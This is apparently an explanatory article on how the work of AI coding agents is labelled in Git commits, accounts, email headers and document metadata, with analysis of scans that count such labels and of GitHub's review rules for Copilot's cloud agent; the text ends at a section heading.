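# Labelling commits, emails and documents produced by AI agents

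## Commits, accounts, headers and metadata: where a label can sit

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a person's task in steps, choosing for itself which files to open, commands to run and messages to send. Unlike a chatbot, which returns its text to the person who asked, an agent can act on other people's systems, so its output often reaches people who never asked for it, such as a volunteer who maintains free software or a colleague who receives an email. Labelling this output means attaching a statement that an AI agent made it or helped to make it. A label can be a visible notice for human readers, such as a sentence at the foot of an email, or a machine-readable mark for software, such as a field in a file's metadata.

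Software development is the easiest place to see how labels are used, because programmers keep dated, often public records of who changed what. They keep most of those records in Git, a program that stores the history of a project's files.

### Inside a commit

Each entry in that history is a commit, a snapshot of every file in the project at one moment, with a note on who made the change and why. Someone who wants to contribute to a project they do not control usually opens a pull request, a page on a hosting service such as GitHub that proposes adding a set of commits to the project. The person who can accept or refuse it is the maintainer. From here on, the sender is whoever puts an agent's work in front of others, and the reviewer is whoever decides what to do with it (here the maintainer).

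According to the documentation of Git's data model, a commit has five required parts: the ID of the snapshot, the IDs of any parent commits, an author with a time, a committer with a time, and a message. Here is an invented example in roughly the layout that Git stores, with the long IDs cut short:

```
tree 7be20c91d4
parent e03f5a6612
author Dana Reyes <dana@example.com> 1790500000 +0000
committer Ola Lind <ola@example.com> 1790586400 +0000

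Fix swapped day and month in export

The export script ignored the user's date setting.
It now reads the setting before it writes the file.

Co-authored-by: Example Agent <agent@example.com>
Signed-off-by: Dana Reyes <dana@example.com>
```

The large numbers are times, in seconds since the start of 1970. Author and committer differ here because two people handled the change. The handbook *Pro Git*, quoted in the mailing-list thread *The difference between author and committer*, defines the author as the person who originally wrote the work and the committer as the person who last applied it. In projects that take changes by email, the maintainer who applies a change becomes its committer. If a maintainer accepts the contributor's original commit unchanged, the contributor remains both author and committer.

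None of the five parts is meant for naming the tool that produced the change. A sender who wants to record an agent's role has to name the agent in the author or committer field, or mention it in the message.

The commit also has an ID, which does not appear in the stored text because Git computes it from that text. The ID is a cryptographic hash, a fixed-length string that changes if even one character of the input changes. The input includes the message and its co-author line, so deleting that line produces a different commit with a different ID. Nobody can edit a commit in place; Git's "amend" command makes a new commit with the same parent and leaves the old one unchanged.

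The commit ID offers limited protection because it lets a reviewer check the commit's contents against it but does not show that an earlier version had a label. The earlier version stays for a while in a log on the machine where someone made the change, but Git does not share those logs with other copies of the project, so the reviewer sees an ordinary commit with no label. The same happens with any operation that writes a new commit with a new message, including the squash merge, which combines all the commits of a pull request into one.

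### Trailers

The last two lines of the example are trailers. A trailer is a "Key: value" line at the end of a commit message, modelled loosely on email headers. Trailers are the closest thing Git has to a standard place for an AI label. Software can extract them without interpreting the prose above them.

For that to work, the line has to stand in the right place and have the right form. The manual page for Git's trailer command sets out the rules:

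- The trailers must form a group with a blank line before it, and the group must come at the end of the message (or just before a line of three dashes, which marks where an emailed change begins).
- Either every line in the group is a trailer, or at least a quarter of the lines are and one of them is a trailer that Git itself generates or that the user has configured.
- The key may not contain a space.

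Small slips therefore turn a machine-readable mark into plain text. Git parses "Assisted-by: Example Agent" as a trailer, but not "Assisted by: Example Agent", which has a space in the key, or "Made with Example Agent", which has no key. If someone adds a closing paragraph of thanks below a valid co-author line, that line is no longer in the last group and Git's parser skips it. A script that counts labels would miss all three, though a human reader would notice no difference.

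An agent that runs the commit command can add its own label in the same step, because the command accepts trailers as an option. Users can also configure Git to fill in a trailer automatically with a small script, or to run a script on every commit message. Another setting replaces an existing trailer with a new one that has the same key, so it can overwrite a label.

Git can parse any key, but according to scivision.dev's *Git trailer commit multiple authors*, it has no built-in notion of a co-author, and "Co-authored-by" is a convention that services such as GitHub and GitLab have adopted. When GitHub introduced the feature in *Commit together with co-authors*, it promised every named author credit in the pull request and in their contribution graph, the public chart of a user's activity. For the commit to count as a contribution, the co-author's email address must belong to their account,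 according to GitHub's *Creating a commit with multiple authors or on behalf of an organization*. An agent whose address belongs to an account can therefore get the same treatment as a human colleague.

### Nobody checks the names

All of this depends on what the sender chooses to write. Git takes the author's and committer's names from settings on the user's computer. By convention these are personal names, but Git doesn't enforce any form, and the name doesn't affect authentication. The user can also override the author for a single commit. People and agents can therefore commit under each other's names.

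By default, GitHub does not check that a commit came from the person whose email address it carries. Falco's *Git has a feature to "sign" commits* describes a user, Jen, who enters Falco's email address in her settings, makes a commit and uploads it to her own repository with her own GitHub login. GitHub then shows the commit under Falco's name, with a link to his profile. GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits* acknowledges the problem and recommends signing commits cryptographically. But a signature does little to verify an AI label because, as ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy* explains, it covers only the committer and not the other contributors named in the commit. A signed commit with "Co-authored-by: Example Agent" shows that the holder of a certain key committed that text, but readers still have only the committer's word that an agent had any part in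 the work.

So labelling can fail because an agent's work has no label or because work done without AI has a false one.

### Accounts, emails, documents and plain text

**Account names.** GitHub shows every pull request and comment under the account that posted it. A vendor can give its agent its own account (an agent account), with a name like "example-agent[bot]", so that reviewers see the label before reading the code. This label is somewhat harder to fake than the others because posting requires a login. But the login only proves whose credentials were used, since a person can paste in code an agent wrote and an agent can post with a person's credentials. The name shown can also depend on a setting. TinaCMS's *Git Co-Authoring and GitHub Authoring* describes an app, not an AI agent, that can open pull requests either as its own bot or under the user's name. Even with the second option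 on, the bot's name appears whenever the user's account lacks the necessary permission, so the name isn't a reliable sign of who did the work.

**Email headers.** An email has header lines above its body, such as From, Subject and Date. Mail programs show a few of these and hide the rest. A sending program can add its own lines, so a label could be a header such as "X-AI-Generated: yes" (an invented example). Filters could read it easily, and most people would never see it. Receiving servers often check that a message comes from the domain it names, but they can't check whether a line about AI authorship is true.

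**Document properties.** Word-processor files and PDFs store properties alongside the text, including the title, the author, the program that created the file and, in many formats, custom fields that anyone can define. A label can go in any of these. The word processor typically fills in the author from the user's settings, much as Git does, and the user can overwrite it in a dialogue box. Readers of a printed page or a pasted paragraph don't see these properties.

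The simplest label is **visible text**, a sentence in the work itself. It can be a line in a pull request's description, a notice on the first page of a report, or a footer such as "An AI agent drafted this message". It needs no special software, and it stays with the text as long as people copy it with the rest. It is harder for software to recognize because senders word it differently, and it is easy to delete.

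### What a label asserts

Labels in the same place can mean different things. One may mean that an agent wrote the work. Another may mean only that an agent assisted, which could be anything from drafting half the code to finishing a line a programmer had begun. A third may mean that a named person is responsible for the work, however it was produced.

The "Co-authored-by" tag blurs the first two. The Git project's guide for contributors, as amended in *Merge branch 'js/contributor-docs-updates' into maint-2.43*, uses it for people who exchanged drafts of a change before submitting it, and uses a separate tag, "Helped-by", for someone who suggested ideas without supplying the exact changes. Both definitions assume humans, and the distinction is hard to apply to a tool that produces ideas and code in the same reply. The Linux kernel's developers have adopted a different tag for AI tools, "Assisted-by".

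The Apache Software Foundation's draft *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags* would name the human as author wherever the human made the substantive creative choices. This would apply even if an AI tool drafted a whole function, provided the human selected, edited, reviewed and integrated the result. The rule is sensible for deciding credit, but less helpful to a reviewer who wants to know how much of the code an AI tool generated, because two contributors with the same author line may have written very different amounts themselves.

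The "Signed-off-by" trailer, which predates AI agents, records who takes responsibility for a commit. Its exact meaning depends on the project, according to Git's manual. It may certify that the committer has the right to submit the work under the project's licence. In the invented commit above, Dana Reyes signs off on work she shares with an agent. Her sign-off does not conflict with the other trailer, which describes how the change was made. The distinction between how work was made and who is responsible for it also matters outside software. The EU's disclosure rule for AI-generated text makes an exception where a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

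A count of co-author lines includes both commits that an agent wrote entirely and commits where it only fixed a typo, so anyone who counts labels has to decide which claim they are counting.

### What a count of labels can tell

Suppose that decision is made, and every item in some collection either is AI-made or is not. Three quantities then describe the situation. Let *a* be the true share of items that are AI-made. Let *d* be the disclosure rate, the share of AI-made items that carry a label. Let *f* be the rate of false labels, the share of the other items that carry one anyway. The share of all items with a label, the declared share, is the sum of the true labels and the false ones:

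declared share = *a·d* + (1 − *a*)·*f*

A reviewer looking at an item without a label has a different question: how likely is it that an agent made this one? The answer is the number of unlabelled AI-made items divided by the number of all unlabelled items:

chance that an unlabelled item is AI-made = *a*(1 − *d*) / [*a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)]

In an invented project with 1,000 commits, agents made 400, and 100 of those carry a label. No labels are false. So *a* is 0.4, *d* is 0.25 and *f* is 0. The declared share is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Of the 900 unlabelled commits, 300 are AI-made, which is one in three. Someone who read the 10% as the share of AI work in the project would underestimate it by a factor of four.

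An outsider usually sees only the declared share. If no labels are false, a declared share of 10% means that agents made at least 10% of the commits. They could have made exactly 10% and labelled every one, or made all the commits and labelled a tenth. If some labels are false, the agents' share could be lower than the declared share. For example, if 5% of the 600 human commits in the example also carried a label, there would be 30 more labels and the declared share would rise to 13%, although the agents had made no more commits. Only 100 of the 130 labels, about 77%, would then be true. The AI-made share of the unlabelled commits would hardly change, at 300 out of 870, or 34%.

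The same confusion can affect trends. If a vendor changes a default so that 200 of the 400 AI-made commits carry a label instead of 100, the declared share doubles to 20%. A chart of that share would look like a surge in AI coding, although nobody's use of agents has changed.

The formulas also assume that the collection is uniform, which no real collection is. If a sender labels everything an agent makes, *d* is 1, and a missing label means that no agent was involved. If a sender never labels anything, *d* and *f* are both 0, and the chance that an agent was involved stays at *a*, the reviewer's estimate for that sender before checking for a label.

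## Claude Code's default co-author line and the counts built on it

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. A programmer starts it inside a project, describes a change in ordinary language, and lets it edit files, run tests and commit the result. Most of the AI labels that researchers find in public commit messages come from it. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) surveyed 22,854 popular GitHub repositories (a repository is a project's files and their history). Among the projects that had written instructions for agents and at least one AI-marked commit in their latest hundred, 88% had a marker from Claude.

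That figure is not a reliable measure of market share, because Claude Code adds a label by default and some other tools do not.

### How the line gets in, and how users take it out

Claude Code has no private channel to Git. According to DeployHQ's *Claude Code Git & Source Control*, it runs the ordinary Git program on the user's computer, and by default it ends each commit message with a co-author trailer that names the Claude model. In one version from 2026 the default text was a line reading "Generated with Claude Code", then a blank line, then a trailer like this:

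```
Co-Authored-By: Claude Sonnet 4.6 <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

The email address in the co-author line is a better search term for scripts than the name, because the name changes with the model and the address doesn't. In web sessions, Claude Code also adds a link to the session, which can be turned off with a separate setting.

The default dates from June 2025 or earlier. *Customizing Claude Code Commit Authorship with includeCoAuthoredBy* (2025), a blog post from that month, describes the line as automatic and explains how to remove it by setting `includeCoAuthoredBy` to false. That setting is now obsolete, and its replacement, `attribution`, takes one text for commits and another for pull requests. Setting `attribution` to false removes both labels, but in older versions the user has to make both texts empty.

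Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* gives an example `attribution` value that sets the commit text to a robot emoji followed by "Generated with Claude Code" and leaves the pull-request text empty. If a user copied it, people reading the commits would still see that Claude Code was used. But the commits would have no trailer, because the line has no key, and the pull requests would have no label.

According to the same documentation, a settings file that a project shares with all its contributors overrides a user's general settings, a contributor's private file for that project overrides the shared file, and settings that an employer manages override everything. One person can therefore switch the label on or off for a whole team, and a company can do so in a way that no employee can undo.

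Claude Code can only label the commits it makes. If a programmer has it write the code but runs the commit command by hand, the commit message has no co-author line unless the programmer adds one.

People who turn the line off may still disclose the agent in other ways. *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software* (2025) recommends settings that disable the co-author line and put "Claude Code" in the author and committer fields instead. This credits the agent more strongly than the default does, but a script that searches only for co-author lines would count these commits as unlabelled.

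### Codex, Cursor and OpenCode

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, added no label to commit messages until early 2026, according to *Codex CLI Commit Attribution*, a post on an independent blog. On 17 February 2026, OpenAI's developers merged a change that added a `commit_attribution` setting. If the user doesn't set it, Codex adds "Co-authored-by: Codex" with an OpenAI address. The user can enter different text to replace this label or leave the text empty to turn it off. The claim about the default comes from the blog, not OpenAI, so it deserves some caution.

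The post also says that early prototypes added the line with a hook, a script that Git runs on every commit message. The released version instead puts an instruction in the model's prompt, and the model writes the trailer along with the rest of the message. A model can fail to follow an instruction, so some of the agent's commits may lack the line, which would slightly lower the disclosure rate. The hook in the post wouldn't miss any because it adds the line to every commit, but it therefore falsely labels those the programmer wrote alone.

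According to the post, as of March 2026 a company's administrators could not force the Codex setting on their engineers, although they can with Claude Code. A project can still share a Codex configuration file that sets it.

Public commits contain some traces of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and OpenCode, another coding agent. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, found no Cursor commits in data up to October 2025. A later scan of widely used packages found one commit with a Cursor co-author line in December 2025 and 48 in March 2026. Either Cursor or its users changed how they handled labels in between. The same scan found 69 labels naming OpenCode in a year, which may mean that few people used it on those projects or that few of its commits were labelled.

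### A scan of 5,682 repositories

That scan, from August 2026, looked at the packages that other software depends on most. It began with 8,605 packages from sixteen registries, the public catalogues from which programmers install code. Many packages share a repository, and some are not on GitHub. That left 5,682 repositories, of which 3,533 had at least one commit in the year to 29 July 2026. For each commit, software from CHAOSS, a project that develops measures of open-source work, looked for four signals:

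- a known AI agent as author or committer
- a known AI identity in a co-author trailer
- an "Assisted-by" trailer naming an AI tool or model
- a form of label specific to one tool

The scan did not count passing mentions of a tool's name. It also checked what each "Assisted-by" trailer named, because people use that tag to thank each other, and one raw match credited a human programmer, Daniel Stenberg. It checked repositories' permanent IDs as well, because listed addresses can go out of date. The address for one small JavaScript utility now leads to an unrelated blockchain project, which would have added 3,135 commits and 273 AI labels to the counts.

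Of 589,798 commits, 17,279 (2.93%) had at least one of the four signals. The monthly rate was 0.48% in August 2025. It passed 3% in February 2026 and 5% in March, then stayed between 4.58% and 5.32%, the July rate. The share of active repositories with a labelled commit also rose, from 2.4% to 15.4%.

Nearly all of the growth came from labels that declare assistance, such as co-author lines, which went from 0.08% of commits to 4.92%. (The rest of the findings are commits under an agent's own name, nearly all from Copilot's agent account.)

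These rates are declared shares, and a commit that changes one line counts as much in them as one that changes ten thousand.

### Why RedMonk found about half a per cent

RedMonk, a software industry analyst firm, had made a similar count for the first half of 2026 and found AI labels on less than 1% of commits. Its analyst Stephen O'Grady checked fifteen large projects for two signals, a known agent as author and a known AI identity in a co-author line. The August scan repeated his count, then applied each set of signals to each set of projects. The figures below are for the first half of 2026 and leave out merge commits, which mostly join two lines of history.

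| Projects | Commits | RedMonk's two signals | All four signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedMonk's fifteen | 17,323 | 94 (0.54%) | 182 (1.05%) |
| Widely used packages | 308,354 | 11,002 (3.57%) | 12,720 (4.13%) |

The choice of projects explains most of the gap, since changing the projects adds three percentage points and changing the signals adds about half a point. O'Grady chose projects with many contributors and deliberately favoured the programming language C, whereas the package list includes many smaller, newer and company-run projects. Zarzycki's survey also suggests that C projects have adopted agents more slowly. In that survey, 13% of C projects included written instructions for agents, compared with 41% of projects in TypeScript, a language common in web development.

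The extra signals still matter more than half a point suggests. They nearly double the number of labelled commits in RedMonk's fifteen projects. In go-git, a Git library among the packages, 269 of 731 commits have a valid label, but RedMonk's two signals identify only 12 of those 269.

### One tool and a few projects

The jump in early 2026 came almost entirely from Claude Code. Its co-author line appeared in 97 commits in December, 325 in January, 753 in February and 2,037 in March. Over the same months, Cursor's count rose from 1 to 48 and Copilot's from 1 to 2. If programmers in general had become more willing to disclose AI use, the other tools' counts should have risen by similar amounts, allowing for how many people use each tool.

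A new default can't explain the jump either, because Claude Code had been adding the line since at least June 2025. Increased use is a more likely cause. Anthropic released two new models in February, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and March was the first full month with both. But the count had already tripled in January, so the new models explain at most part of the increase. Claude Code was spreading to new projects and doing more of the work in each. Between December and March, the number of repositories with these lines rose from 39 to 190, and the average number of these lines in each rose from about 2.5 to nearly 11.

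The labels are also unevenly spread. Ten repositories account for 40.8% of the year's findings and a hundred account for 84.9%, while more than four in five active repositories have none. The main reason is probably that people don't decide about labels one commit at a time. Someone adopts an agent for a project, leaves its label on, and the same line appears in hundreds of commits. Busy projects can also collect more labels than quiet ones.

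Company decisions have the same effect on a larger scale. In NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, 6.84% of commits had a label. A handful of accounts, most of them Microsoft's, supplied 2,716 of the 2,842 labelled commits. Without those accounts, the rate falls to 0.88%.

### A fifth of projects, a few per cent of commits

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found much higher figures in *Agentic Much?* because they counted projects. They searched 128,018 active GitHub projects, each with at least 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits, for traces of agents between January 2025 and 21 February 2026. They looked for labelled commits, pull requests that bore an agent's marks, and files that configure or instruct agents. They also searched the lists of files that projects tell Git to ignore, since an agent's file on such a list suggests that somebody uses the agent privately.

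They found agent files, or mentions of them in those lists, in 15,467 projects. Of the other 112,551 projects, 12,951 had commits with traces of an agent. The lower estimate is therefore 28,418 projects, or 22.20% of the total.

The upper estimate tries to add projects that show nothing at all. Among the projects with file evidence, only 61.03% also had traces in their commits. If agents are equally hard to see in projects without such files, the 12,951 are 61.03% of the true number there:

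12,951 / 0.6103 ≈ 21,220

Adding the 15,467 gives 36,687 projects, or 28.66%. Robbes and colleagues call this a very rough approximation. People who keep an agent's files out of a repository may also be more likely to turn off its label, which would make even the upper estimate too low. An earlier version of the paper gave a range of 15.85% to 22.60%, and both ends have since risen by about six points.

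All of this is consistent with a rate of 2.93% per commit. Suppose that 100 projects have 100 commits each, and that 20 of the projects have 15 labelled commits each while the rest have none. Then 20% of the projects have adopted agents, but only 300 of the 10,000 commits, or 3%, are labelled. A project counts as an adopter after one labelled commit, however many unlabelled commits follow.

The August scan shows the same gap within a single dataset. Labels appear on 2.93% of its commits but in 19.4% of its active repositories (687 of 3,533). If Robbes and colleagues had counted only traces in commits and pull requests, they would have found adoption in 17.5% of projects, which is close to the scan's figure even though the samples and dates differ. Many adopters also show little visible use. Among projects that Robbes and colleagues detected only through commits, half had traces of an agent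 in fewer than 5% of their commits since adoption.

The instruction files also help to show how much the labels miss. In the August scan, 353 repositories had instructions for agents, and 228 of those (65%) had at least one labelled commit. Robbes and colleagues found traces in the commits of 65% of the projects with visible agent files. Khosravani and Mockus, who looked only at Claude's files and Claude's labels, got 64%. In all three collections, about a third of the projects with agent files had no such label or trace in their commits.

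Some of those projects may never have used the agent. A project with one labelled commit and a thousand unlabelled ones counts as visible, so the 65% isn't a disclosure rate either.

### The census of 180 million repositories

Khosravani and Mockus ran the largest of these searches. They used World of Code, an archive that indexes more than 180 million Git repositories from GitHub, GitLab and elsewhere, and looked for twelve agents in snapshots from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026.

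Their main result is that searching the author field alone misses most commits labelled as Claude's. In the October 2025 snapshot, they found 28,154 commits with Anthropic's address in that field. When they added commits whose messages had Claude's co-author line or the "Generated with Claude Code" text, the total rose to 850,157, so the first search had found 3.3% of them. One would expect this, because Claude Code by default leaves the user as author and names itself in the commit message.

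They also compared their commits with AIDev, a separate collection of pull requests by agents from December 2024 to July 2025. The two give almost opposite pictures of which agents people use:

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits found by Khosravani and Mockus |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
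| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Khosravani and Mockus attribute the contrast to differences in workflow. Claude Code usually commits directly, while Codex and Cursor often work on a remote server and send a pull request. A squash merge can then drop the agent's name from the final commit.

The method also affects what kind of work agents seem to do. Devin appears in both collections, and its pull requests were 45% features and 27% fixes, while its direct commits were 21% features and 46% fixes.

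The Codex count also has a simpler problem, because the census searched for "Generated by Codex" or "codex-cli", and neither phrase occurs in the co-author line that Codex reportedly adds. The census found 731 Codex commits across the whole archive in the April 2026 snapshot. The August scan used a broader search and found 236 labels naming Codex in its few thousand repositories, which suggests that the census missed a great many.

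Khosravani and Mockus report that AI-attributed commits rose from 1.6% to 6.7% of non-bot activity between December 2025 and March 2026. They counted only projects with at least one such commit, so the rate across all projects must be lower. They also credit Claude Code with half of the AI-attributed commits in the latest snapshot (886,122 of 1,772,677), but that total excludes Copilot's agent, which had the most commits in the previous snapshot.

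They describe their totals as lower bounds. This is probably right, but it assumes that the search misses more commits than it wrongly includes. When they checked samples by hand, every match on an agent's own address was correct, while matches on message text were correct 75% of the time in the October snapshot and 90.5% in April. Those figures combine several agents, so they can't be used to correct Claude Code's total.

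### Using 7.8 million labels to date adoption

In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) used 7.8 million commits with the co-author line to work out when each of 5,346 developers first used Claude Code. When the line first appeared in a developer's commits, the number of programming languages they used in a month rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9.

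Khosravani and Mockus's count of 7.8 million is far higher than what the census found. The dates differ, they remove copies of projects before counting, and World of Code takes time to pick up recent commits. Even so, the size of the gap is another reason to treat the census totals as incomplete.

The design depends on the label accurately recording first use. Quispe and Xu know that the label appears slightly late, and they allow for a month's delay. The comparison group is a harder problem because it consists of developers whose first label came later, and some of them may already have been using Claude Code with the label off or committing its work by hand. If so, the comparison group had partly changed too, and the study would tend to understate the difference between early adopters and the rest.

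One of their checks removes every commit with Claude's co-author line and measures languages in the rest, which they describe as the developer's unassisted work. About two-thirds of the effect remains, and they take this as evidence that the result is more than a count of the agent's own output. But some of the remaining commits may be agent work without the line, and those would contribute to the remaining effect. The check's reliability depends on how often these developers label agent work, which nobody knows.

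### What moves the counts

The formula for the declared share can be split by tool. If *a*₁ is the share of commits that tool 1 makes and *d*₁ is the share of those that carry a label, and so on for the other tools, then, leaving false labels aside:

declared share = *a*₁·*d*₁ + *a*₂·*d*₂ + …

Suppose two hypothetical tools each make 10% of all commits. The first adds a label by default and most users leave it on, so 80% of its commits have one. The second adds a label only on request, and 5% of its commits have one. The declared share of all commits is 8% plus 0.5%, or 8.5%. The first tool accounts for 94% of the labels but only half of the AI commits. If all its users switched to the second tool and labelled 5% of their commits, the declared share would fall to 1% without any change in how much AI wrote.

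The real figures could have the same flaw. In the August scan, 57% of the labels name Claude Code, 28% Copilot and 1.4% Codex. We can't infer from these shares how much each tool is used, because nobody has measured what share of each tool's commits keeps its label. A rise in one tool's labels is better evidence of rising use, if its default stays the same and its users don't change their habits. Claude Code's default stayed the same during its growth in early 2026, but there is no direct evidence on whether its users' habits did.

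Projects also influence the counts through their instructions to agents. Zarzycki used a language model to sort these instructions by topic and by what they require. Among files with rules about commit messages, 7.4% prohibit naming the AI and 3.5% require it. Among files with rules about pull-request descriptions, more require disclosure (5.7%) than prohibit it (1.9%). These percentages are approximate because a human reviewer often disagreed with the model about an instruction's topic.

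The rules for commits and those for pull requests mostly come from different projects, so they don't show a common policy of disclosing AI use to reviewers while keeping it out of the commit history. But a project that tells its agents to omit the co-author line expects people to use agents. Its maintainers may be fully aware of the AI work in their code, even though a count of its commit labels would be zero.

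## Copilot's own account and agents that act under a person's name

By default, Claude Code leaves the user as the author of a commit and adds its own name in a line below. GitHub does the reverse with its own agent, Copilot cloud agent (called Copilot coding agent until spring 2026), which runs in the background on GitHub's servers. Copilot is the author of every commit, and the person who gave it the task is the co-author. Since March 2026, the commit message has also included an `Agent-Logs-Url` trailer, which is a permanent link to the full log of the session that produced the commit, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*.

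An invented commit of this kind, much simplified, might look like this:

```
Author: Copilot

Accept a second date format in export

Agent-Logs-Url: (link to the session log)
Co-authored-by: Dana Reyes <dana@example.com>
```

A reviewer who opens the log can see how much of the work the agent did, which most AI labels don't show.

The agent also signs its commits, which GitHub shows as "Verified". GitHub announced this change in April in *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026). Before then, anyone could fake a Copilot commit by entering its name and address in their Git settings. A signature is better evidence here than on a person's commit with a co-author line, because GitHub runs the agent and knows whether it made the commit. Reviewers can therefore use the badge to spot most false labels in Copilot's name, but it doesn't help them find agent commits that lack a label.

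### From task to merge

Suppose that Dana Reyes and Ola Lind work on a project that requires one approval before anyone merges a change. Both have write access, which is permission to change the project's files. With GitHub's default settings, Dana's request would go roughly like this:

1. Dana assigns Copilot an issue, a page that describes a bug or a wish. She could also use GitHub's panel for agents, where, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, she can have Copilot research and plan the change before it opens a pull request. Someone without write access couldn't start the agent, and GitHub doesn't show it such people's comments. GitHub also filters out hidden text, in case somebody has planted instructions in the issue.
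2. Copilot starts a branch, a separate line of work, whose name begins with `copilot/`. It can upload commits to that branch and to no other.
3. Before it finishes, the agent checks its code for security flaws, leaked passwords and unsafe dependencies. It also gets a second opinion from Copilot code review, a separate feature that comments on pull requests.
4. Copilot leaves a draft pull request and asks Dana to review it. The agent cannot mark the draft as ready, approve it or merge it.
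5. The project's workflows, scripts that GitHub runs to test new code among other things, don't start yet. Dana reads the change and clicks "Approve and run workflows". She has to look first because workflows can have access to passwords and other secrets.
6. Dana wants a clearer error message, so she mentions `@copilot` in a comment, and the agent adds a commit.
7. Dana marks the draft as ready, but her approval doesn't count towards the one that the project requires. Ola reviews the change, approves it and merges it.

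If Dana had instead mentioned Copilot on her own pull request, the agent would have added its commits to her branch. The page would show that Dana opened the pull request, and a reviewer would have to look at the individual commits to see what Copilot contributed.

### Rules that depend on the account

Dana's approval doesn't count because people can't approve their own pull requests on GitHub, and GitHub treats the person who gave Copilot the task like an author. Dana didn't open this pull request, so without that rule she could ask for the code and approve it herself, and one person would satisfy a requirement meant for two. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, another reviewer must approve the change. In a project that doesn't require approvals, Dana could review and merge the agent's work alone.

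Because Copilot has its own identity, administrators can also exempt it from selected rules while keeping them for people, an option GitHub announced in *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025). At the time, the agent couldn't sign commits, and GitHub disabled it in any project with a rule it couldn't follow. The exemption let projects that required signatures use the agent without dropping the requirement for everyone.

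GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced another setting in March, which removes the click in step 5. The tests then start sooner, but the agent's code runs before any person has looked at it. GitHub acknowledges this risk and requires the click by default.

According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), a project can now let Copilot code review give an approval that counts towards the required number. This too is off by default. Where a project turns it on, people can no longer tell from the number of approvals how many people have read a change. This makes it more important that GitHub separately requires a human to review and merge the cloud agent's drafts.

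Billing also depends on the type of account. A bot has no Copilot licence, so an automatic review of its pull request can't be charged to one. In August, GitHub (2026) began billing the organisation for these reviews, if the organisation allows reviews for people without a licence.

In all of these cases, software acts on an AI label, and this works because GitHub controls the account. GitHub's rulesets can also check the wording of a commit message or the email address in a commit, but the sender writes both.

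Having to click to run workflows on Copilot's work might drive people towards agents without a label. If an agent on Dana's own computer writes the same code and she uploads it under her own name, she doesn't have to click to run the tests. The approval rule shouldn't have this effect, because Dana couldn't approve her own pull request either.

### Credit moves back towards the person

In June 2026 GitHub changed how it credits Copilot's work. In automatic release notes, which list the changes in a new version of a program, the credit used to be "by @copilot". It is now "by @monalisa with @copilot", where monalisa is a sample user (GitHub, *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests*, 2026). A new dashboard names authors in a similar way. These labels are better than the old ones because they name both the agent and the person who set it to work.

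The change to searches is less helpful for counting a person's own pull requests. A search for one person's pull requests now also returns those that Copilot opened for them, according to GitHub's *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches* (2026). GitHub scheduled the same change for 16 July in the interfaces that scripts use. A researcher who ran the same query through those interfaces before and after that date could mistake the added Copilot pull requests for a jump in the person's own output.

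Putting a person's name on an agent's work can also overstate their involvement. Copilot can run as an automation, on a schedule or in response to an event, and GitHub attributes the resulting pull requests to whoever set the automation up. That person can't approve them, so the two-person rule still holds. But a reviewer can't assume that the person named asked for this particular change, because they may have written the instructions months earlier.

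### A flat count, mostly from Microsoft

Agent accounts remain rare in the commit history of widely used software. In the August scan described above, they made 0.40% of commits in August 2025 and 0.41% in July 2026. Copilot authored 4,613 of the year's agent-account commits, and the coding agent Devin came next with 38.

More than half of these commits came from repositories owned by Microsoft, which also owns GitHub. In the NuGet registry, agent accounts in Microsoft's repositories made 2,634 of the 2,842 labelled commits. The count is therefore weak evidence of what people on other projects think of agent accounts.

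The monthly rate was similar at the start and end of the year, but it also varied considerably in between, peaking at 1.33%. Copilot's agent made 745 commits in 85 repositories in March, then 208 in 35 repositories in July. Some projects used it in short bursts. For example, isort, a tool that tidies Python code, had 49 of the agent's commits in March and none afterwards, and one of Microsoft's Azure repositories went from 275 in February to 28 in March. Some of these teams may have stopped using agents or switched to ones that run on their own computers. The scan can't distinguish the two if the new agent's commits have no label.

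### Agents that use a person's login

Claude Code and the version of Codex that runs on a programmer's computer usually use the Git settings and login already on that computer. Git then records the programmer as both author and committer of the agent's commits. If the agent opens a pull request or posts a comment, it appears under the programmer's account.

According to GitHub's guide to account types, GitHub attributes any action to the user account that takes it. So if Claude Code opens a pull request with Dana's login, the page shows Dana as the person who opened it. A reader will naturally assume that Dana wrote the description and chose to submit the code, and only a label in the text could correct that impression. GitHub's special rules for Copilot don't apply, because GitHub records the work as a person's.

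People who manage such systems disagree about whether this is a problem. Imperial College London's *Service accounts* advises against running automated tasks through a personal account, partly because this makes them harder to tell from work done by hand. In September 2025 Dust, a company that sells AI agents for workplaces, introduced an option to have issues and comments appear under the user's name instead of its bot's. Dust says in *GitHub Tool now supports personal credentials* (2025) that this makes audit trails clearer.

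Both claims are reasonable, because an auditor may want to know who authorised an action or what carried it out. If ten employees share one bot, its name alone doesn't show which of them authorised the action, while an employee's name alone doesn't show that the bot carried it out. Copilot's commits identify both the person and the agent, and Dust could have done the same by naming the user and the bot together.

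Naming the person can also cause problems, however. In *Background Agents*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, a user with two GitHub accounts reported that Cursor's background agents made commits in late 2025 that named both `cursoragent` and the user's main account, although the work belonged to the second account. The pull request publicly linked two accounts that the user wanted to keep separate. This is a single complaint about one version of the program, but any system that names the person behind an agent needs to identify that person correctly.

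### Who answers for a machine account

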